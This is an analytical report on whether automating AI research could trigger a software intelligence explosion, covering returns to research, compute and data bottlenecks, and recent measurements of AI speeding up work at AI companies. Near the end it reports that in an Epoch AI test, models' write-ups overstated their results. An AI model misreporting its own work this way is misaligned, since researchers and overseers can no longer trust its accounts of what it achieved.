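Gains in AI capability cannot sustain software progress without gains in efficiency, because the workforce stays the same size. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AIs that do the work of another 9,000. If the AIs learn to do more tasks, the laboratory can allocate its workforce better, but it still has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. Once that workforce is well allocated, further gains in capability add nothing. This is again the case of constant R, in which every doubling takes longer than the last.

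Tadepalli turns these two failures into two conditions. As the technology level A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the human-only share of tasks shrinks by μ% (mu). An explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Efficiency returns, which correspond to r in the earlier argument, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research doubles for that same doubling of cumulative research. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates, so a very high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other.

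Unlike the earlier argument, this one allows an intelligence explosion without full automation. In the model, the share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero, but it can shrink fast enough for the ceiling to keep rising ahead of the AI workforce.

### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has doubled about every 9.0 months. He measures research input by staff numbers at the leading AI companies, which have doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. Dividing 9.7 by 9.0 gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

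Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the length of tasks instead. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli converts the growth of time horizons into capability returns in four steps.

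1. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days.
2. Software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and bigger training runs for the rest. With training compute fixed, the horizon would double about every 285 days.
3. The next step is to work out how much research each doubling automates, which depends on how working hours divide between short tasks and long ones. Tadepalli fits a curve called a Pareto distribution to the long tasks in METR's collection. It implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
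4. The human-only share therefore shrinks by more than two-thirds a year. Comparing that rate with the growth of research input, and allowing for σ, gives capability returns of 3.45.

At that level, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about elevenfold, when a doubling would be enough.

To see how much the answer depends on the inputs, Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation. He gave each of six inputs a range of plausible values, drew a value for each at random, checked both conditions, and repeated the process 200,000 times.

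| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws. In 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7%, only efficiency did, and in another 7%, neither did.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different but equally reasonable ranges would give a different share. The data are noisy and describe past AI development, which may differ from how companies do research now. The model also simplifies heavily, for example by leaving out experimental compute. A result near 50% mostly reflects a main estimate close to the threshold with wide uncertainty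 on both sides.

His finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust, because it depends only on which of the two returns is smaller. Efficiency returns were smaller in 80% of draws.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a draw produces an explosion. Knowing the other five inputs would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

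Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of four measurements that differ widely. The most relevant, which he gives half the weight, tracks how quickly the price of a given score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. It implies that efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year, but it covers only openly available models over a short period. Two others track training efficiency and imply rises of about 2.7-fold a year for language models and 2.5-fold for computer vision.

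The fourth is far lower. It comes from a study that retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The study found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. Changes whose benefits did not depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9% a year.

Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using only the price measurement and about 0.1 using only the scale-independent measurement, which would rule out an explosion. Leaving the scale-independent measurement out of the average raises the main estimate from 1.07 to about 1.26. The choice of weights can therefore change the main estimate by more than the small margin by which it clears the threshold.

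The conclusion can also depend on how research input is measured. If experimental compute counts as an input alongside staff, research input has grown faster, and efficiency returns fall to about 0.8. If the input is instead research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers are growing by only about 23% a year, returns rise above 4. Staff at the leading companies seem a better match for frontier progress, but some of the efficiency measurements go back to 2012, long before the hiring boom that Tadepalli compares them with.

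### How solid is the capability estimate?

The main values give capability returns of 3.45, but the median draw in the simulation gave 2.01, because the ranges for some inputs extend much further below the main values than above them. The curve for task lengths is fitted to 15 tasks that took people between 4 and 18.5 hours, while important research projects can take months. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour instead, capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has a similar effect. The condition still holds after either change alone, but it fails when both are made, because returns then fall to about 0.5.

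METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear goals, automatic scoring, and little need for background knowledge of a particular project. An AI that can finish a well-defined eight-hour task may still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing. If that skill improves more slowly than time horizons suggest, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than in the model.

Other simplifications make an explosion look less likely than it may be. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that becomes much better than the best human at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task, though some forecasts give this kind of superhuman judgement a central role. The model also excludes full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. Full automation would remove the human ceiling and leave only the efficiency condition. That condition held in 56% of draws,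 so on these numbers an explosion would still be only slightly more likely than not.

In this model, a government could also prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, however fast capability grew, by holding efficiency returns at or below 1, because both conditions are necessary. At the main estimate, this would require cutting returns by about 6%. If the true value were at the top of the 95% interval, it would require a cut of about 60%. A government could not tell from the available data which cut it needed.

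## Could computing power, data or algorithmic ideas run out?

If hardware stayed fixed, a growing population of AI researchers would have to share the same chips for experiments. They would also need training data for each new model and ideas worth testing. A shortage of computing power, data or ideas could end a software intelligence explosion early, even if the returns to research are high enough to start one.

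### Replacing compute with labor

More researchers can make better use of the same chips. They can choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs sooner. How far this can go depends on σ, which here describes how well labor replaces compute, not how well one research task replaces another. Economists often write the relationship as:

research effort = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

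K is compute and L is labor. The two factors of ½ give them equal weight, which is a simplifying assumption. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. In the table, K and L both start at 1, so research effort also starts at 1. Labor then grows while compute stays fixed.

| σ | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
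| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r still only has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of research feeds back, so with equal weights r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, adding labor can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

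### What AI companies chose to buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company uses more compute per employee, and the increase is larger if compute can easily replace staff. If wages double relative to compute prices, a σ of 1 implies twice as much compute per employee, and a σ of 2 implies four times as much.

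In their baseline model, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes. They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier models. Tests on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so experiments may have to grow along with the models. In this version, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

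The two models disagree because the price of compute and the price of a frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that the share of their spending on staff fell, as happens when buyers can replace one input with the other. But frontier models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a rising share of their money on experiments, which is how buyers behave when they cannot do without something.

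The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development compute on experiments that year implies that research compute was nine times training compute. A constant error would not bias σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The problem is worse for the frontier version, because a fixed ratio means each company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, and that number is one of the two inputs the model is meant to compare. The baseline has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ unchanged. Instead, σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

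### Why compute might matter only late

Without a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI, some researchers have borrowed one from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to American manufacturing, where σ between labor and capital is about 0.7. If the two inputs are weighted equally, that value would cap AI software progress at about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers were added.

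Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research:

- Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by only about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Their estimates cover more workers, but not cleverer or faster ones. Eight AI researchers answered a survey about raising every researcher at a company from the level of its median employee to that of its best. Their median guess was that progress would go six times as fast.
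- Substitution gets easier once firms have reorganised around the input they have plenty of. This takes human firms years, but fast-thinking AIs might do it in weeks.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips.
- Researchers need only one route to better AI that uses little compute, such as very small experiments or better tools around an existing model.

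Davidson responds to the objection that small experiments don't help because only frontier-sized ones matter. He says training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a σ of 0, at least if the progress came from research and not from the growth of the training runs themselves.

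Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective compute (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 in less than a year despite any compute limits.

At the lower end of his range, progress would slow sooner than he suggests. With a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labor raises research effort about tenfold, compared with 32-fold at a σ of 1. The range also depends on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that unlimited superhuman labor could speed up progress at least 30-fold on today's chips. He acknowledges that a sceptic could simply deny this.

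### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

A shortage of compute could hold progress back by limiting training runs as well as experiments. Some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might find good ideas but gain little from them.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the sources of that gain. The lowest of Tadepalli's four measurements of efficiency comes from their study.

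Researchers trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, raised the total to about 76. That left a factor of about 290 in the overall efficiency gain unexplained.

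Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. The main language model design before 2017 was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which replaced it, needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They extrapolated this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that the transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

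If they are right, much of a decade's seemingly steady invention came from two inventions whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. Those benefits would stop growing if hardware were fixed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, gives 0.95, just too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

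The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Researchers have also put far less work into tuning LSTMs for large runs than into tuning transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of scale effect and found it negligible, but they fitted equations to the records of published models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained the competing designs themselves. Cunningham and colleagues accept the Gundlach result as conclusive evidence against the usual assumption that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

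Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless doubt that it rules out an explosion on fixed hardware. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than anyone would own, and could not have tested them anyway. If compute stopped growing, researchers could search for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

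This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence from the past without showing that many such methods remain to be found. University laboratories have worked under tight compute limits for years, yet the transformer's advantage still grows with scale.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress by measuring how much AI has improved, subtracting what extra compute explains, and crediting algorithms with the rest. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that most of the rest comes from better training data. If so, progress could slow when developers run out of better data to collect.

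Ho and colleagues concluded that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, so a limited supply of text need not hold AI back. But their method could not cleanly distinguish better algorithms from better-chosen documents. Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that most software progress might instead come from data quality.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the effects of newer training text and newer training recipes. They took a public recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12. Replacing the 2019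 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

This supports Millidge for the period since 2019. It is also consistent with the finding that the transformer mattered most between 2012 and 2023, because every recipe Patel and Han tested came after the switch to transformers. Small models probably exaggerate the value of careful filtering, since they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Patel and Han also think better recipes mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models cannot measure.

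Most of the text collections were different selections from the same crawl of the web. Developers can filter a fixed collection only so far, and Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of gain as a one-time boost. But AI could speed up the work while it lasts. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could test many of these improvements just by training models on different data and comparing the results.

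### Can AI make its own training data?

AI can already make some of its own training data, most easily where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in an "environment", such as a coding exercise with automatic tests, and learns from its successful attempts. Some of these attempts can be better than anything a person has written. AI can also build environments. Setting a hard problem and checking the answers is often easier than solving it.

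Forethought divides possible data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage, and expects quantity to cause little trouble. Better software needs less data to reach the same ability, and a laboratory can reuse the same data in every experiment.

The quality of training data gets harder to improve once AI passes human experts. Developers now pay specialists to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Developers also turn existing software into exercises for AI. These methods rely on skill that people already have. An AI that is better than any expert has to produce its own examples, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one, and that uses scarce compute.

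The intelligence explosion itself could make data coverage worse. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. If AI systems doing research invent a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A handful of AI-written papers would not be enough, because current models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. AI might therefore match human researchers when using existing methods but fall behind them after inventing new ones. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects AI to overcome it by writing its own teaching material or finding better ways to learn.

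Forethought's main conclusion is that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. For example, three successive improvements might have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If a lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each still takes less time than the one before.

But this works only if the handicap stays the same. If good examples became steadily harder to make, delaying the first improvement by 50%, the second by 100% and the third by 200%, the three improvements would take 18, 18 and about 20 months. Forethought expects a constant handicap because every new method arrives without human writing about it. That is plausible for the coverage of the examples but less clear for their quality, since checking an answer may become harder as the problems move further beyond what people understand.

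### Ceilings and growth spurts

Ideas could also run out because some algorithms have little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

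AI will probably help model-building most where testing an idea takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where testing takes a lot, as in designing a new architecture. The result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary processes each take half of a laboratory's compute, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100. The compute needed for the same work falls from 100 units to 50.5. Progress looks dramatic for a while, but the laboratory ends up not quite twice as efficient. To go further, AI has to improve the other process too.

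In July 2026, METR published a small test of how quickly current AI agents run out of improvements. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model that human programmers compete to train faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from one run on one narrow task, and better agents may keep improving for longer. Still, it suggests that spending more on the same AI is a poor substitute for having a better one.

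### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues more generally that defenders of the hypothesis have given little support for its strong claim about growth. The hypothesis requires growth to be very fast and to continue until machines are far beyond people. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has to hold through repeated rounds of improvement, but an example such as Turing shows at most that small differences in intelligence matter among humans. Besides ideas getting harder to find, Thorstad points out that a shortage of one input can limit growth even when the others are plentiful, and that physical resources are finite.

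He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. This argument is weaker than the others because it depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a fixed gap in points means a fixed expected score, so a program that gains 100 points in each generation beats its predecessor by the same margin every time. It is hard to say whether that counts as slow progress.

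Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. Researchers now have estimates of r, which are better evidence than examples about Turing. However, those estimates lie on both sides of 1 and come from a period of rapidly growing hardware. At most, they show whether an acceleration could begin, and they provide very little evidence about whether it could continue through ten orders of magnitude. A more modest explosion, in which a few years of progress happen in one year, requires much weaker assumptions.

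### How far could software progress go?

Davidson and Houlden, in their paper for Forethought, tried to put numbers on this. In their scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, so research labor grows 900-fold. The compute for experiments stays fixed. They then simulated what happens next many times, each time drawing values at random from these ranges:

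| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress for each doubling of parallel labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI training is from the limits of efficiency by comparing it with human learning. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that matching human efficiency would be a gain of two to six orders of magnitude. They add another four to ten for gains beyond human efficiency, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to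 their work, with brains that evolved under tight physical constraints.

In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. With the middle values, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, after a roughly 70-fold gain in efficiency. Progress then starts to slow, though from a much higher speed than today's.

| Progress at the 2020–2024 pace | Within one year | Within four months |
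|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means the combined gains from software and extra chips, which raised effective compute about tenfold a year. Three years' worth is a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major new approach to AI.

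In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 32%, probably because this version also uses more favorable values for r and the distance to the limits.

The simulations set σ to 1, so fixed compute reduces the benefit of extra labor but never imposes a ceiling. At a σ of 0.83, the more extreme outcomes would be less likely. Davidson and Houlden began with an r of 1.4 from computer vision, raised it to 4 to count better capabilities and improvements after the main training run, then lowered it in steps to 1.2. One step, from 3 to 1.7, makes some allowance for algorithms that need scale, since the hardware is fixed, and is almost as large as the halving that Forethought later suggested. The middle value of 1.2 therefore rests mostly on judgement, and Davidson and Houlden describe the distance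 to the limits as largely guesswork. Their most useful result is that a large but finite burst of progress does not require extreme assumptions.

### Would the gains spread to other work?

An acceleration could be confined to tasks that a computer can check easily. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow abilities speed up AI research. Broad abilities also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them at close to the same rate. If better algorithms start to help broad abilities less, perhaps because data on other kinds of work is scarce, AI could solve long-standing problems in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while improving slowly at messier jobs.

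Forethought expects the gains to spread, because learning methods transfer between subjects much better than trained models do. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but the learning method behind the game-playing system AlphaZero can train a network to master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for sound, images and controlling agents. AI researchers in a data centre could therefore look for a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, instead of practising every job in the economy. Companies could then gather enough data on each job in a few months.

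This depends on AI finding such a method while working mainly on tasks it can check. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI researchers may be good at raising benchmark scores but less good at making this kind of breakthrough. They accept that a narrow system might find one by accident while trying to improve its scores. If it did, a narrow acceleration could become a broad one quickly and with little warning.

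### Investment could raise the limits

All these limits are tightest when hardware is fixed, but companies will keep buying chips for as long as they can afford them. When σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to compute. If σ is 0.83, today's chips put the ceiling at 32 times the present level. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the ceiling would rise to about 106 times the present level after one year and 350 times after two. Progress could still be very fast, but its pace would depend on factories and power stations as well as software.

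*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with several research sectors that improve one another's productivity. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which can happen even if no single loop is strong enough by itself.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, software research was fully automated, along with only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, which shows how strong the feedback in the equations is and is not a literal forecast. Scarce inputs did not change the result as long as AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough.

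Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware loops are more likely to sustain an acceleration but take longer to start.

Expanding computing power also requires money and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI investment could "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy would not grow fast enough to keep paying for it. They also cite a count of $85 billion worth of American data centre projects cancelled over three years because of local opposition. If software alone is not enough to drive an intelligence explosion, governments could slow one by limiting chips.

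## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

AI is already making AI research faster, though estimates of how much vary widely. The most direct measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

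### The doubling at Anthropic

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

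METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. However, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labor contributes 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Applying that proportion to METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with his conclusion that AI's share is below half. The true share depends on how much Anthropic's research compute grew.

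The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before for reasons other than AI's help with research, which was small at the time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so its doubling is in addition to most of that earlier one.

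Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

The figure matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Anthropic crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment,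 thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

### What the companies count

Companies publish much larger numbers, but most of them measure activity rather than progress. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of about eight times for the second quarter. If the two figures are comparable, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but there is no sign that research sped up by a similar amount.

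One reason is that coding is only part of the job. If it takes up half of a researcher's week, coding 45 times as fast would not quite double the researcher's output. Engineers also ask for more code when it takes less effort to produce, including tools and tests they would not have written by hand.

Anthropic came closer to measuring research itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The effect on output may be modest so far. If Claude had simply taken over 26% of what people used to do, the same staff could do about 35% more work (1 ÷ 0.74). The total effect is probably larger, because Claude also helps with the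 work that people lead.

OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months, which shows how quickly its researchers took up AI agents. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10%, or from 0.01% to 1%, and the second rise would matter much less.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labor in the research organisation, up from less than one in May. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But an agent that runs for eight hours does not necessarily do a person's day of work. Researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four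 to eight hours.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments, but only a minimal fraction of their output was high-level planning. Researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

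### Choosing experiments

Besides writing code, AI research requires deciding what code is worth writing, an ability researchers call "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this ability in AI, designing experiments for a given problem and drawing the right conclusions from the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, such as selecting training data or adjusting a model to resist hostile prompts. In each run, the model being tested proposed experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported back. They used the same coding agent every time so that skill at coding wouldn't affect the result. The model had 40 hours on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

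The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. With about 17 hours of chip time, it could reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

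Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without a similar acceleration. Newer models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner, but the best result they can reach within 40 hours is improving more slowly.

The tasks suited AI better than most research does, because scoring was quick and reliable and the model could see its score on practice data after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the method. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. Models also misjudged chance results. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical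 runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature, but it found none among the human submissions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so TasteVal provides little evidence about whether AI can.

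### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

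In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

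They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing servers. Most of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents did worse at the research itself. They proposed sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human researchers, but discarded them after small, unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

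The agents failed despite criticism from AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, and from their own reviewing tool, which never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

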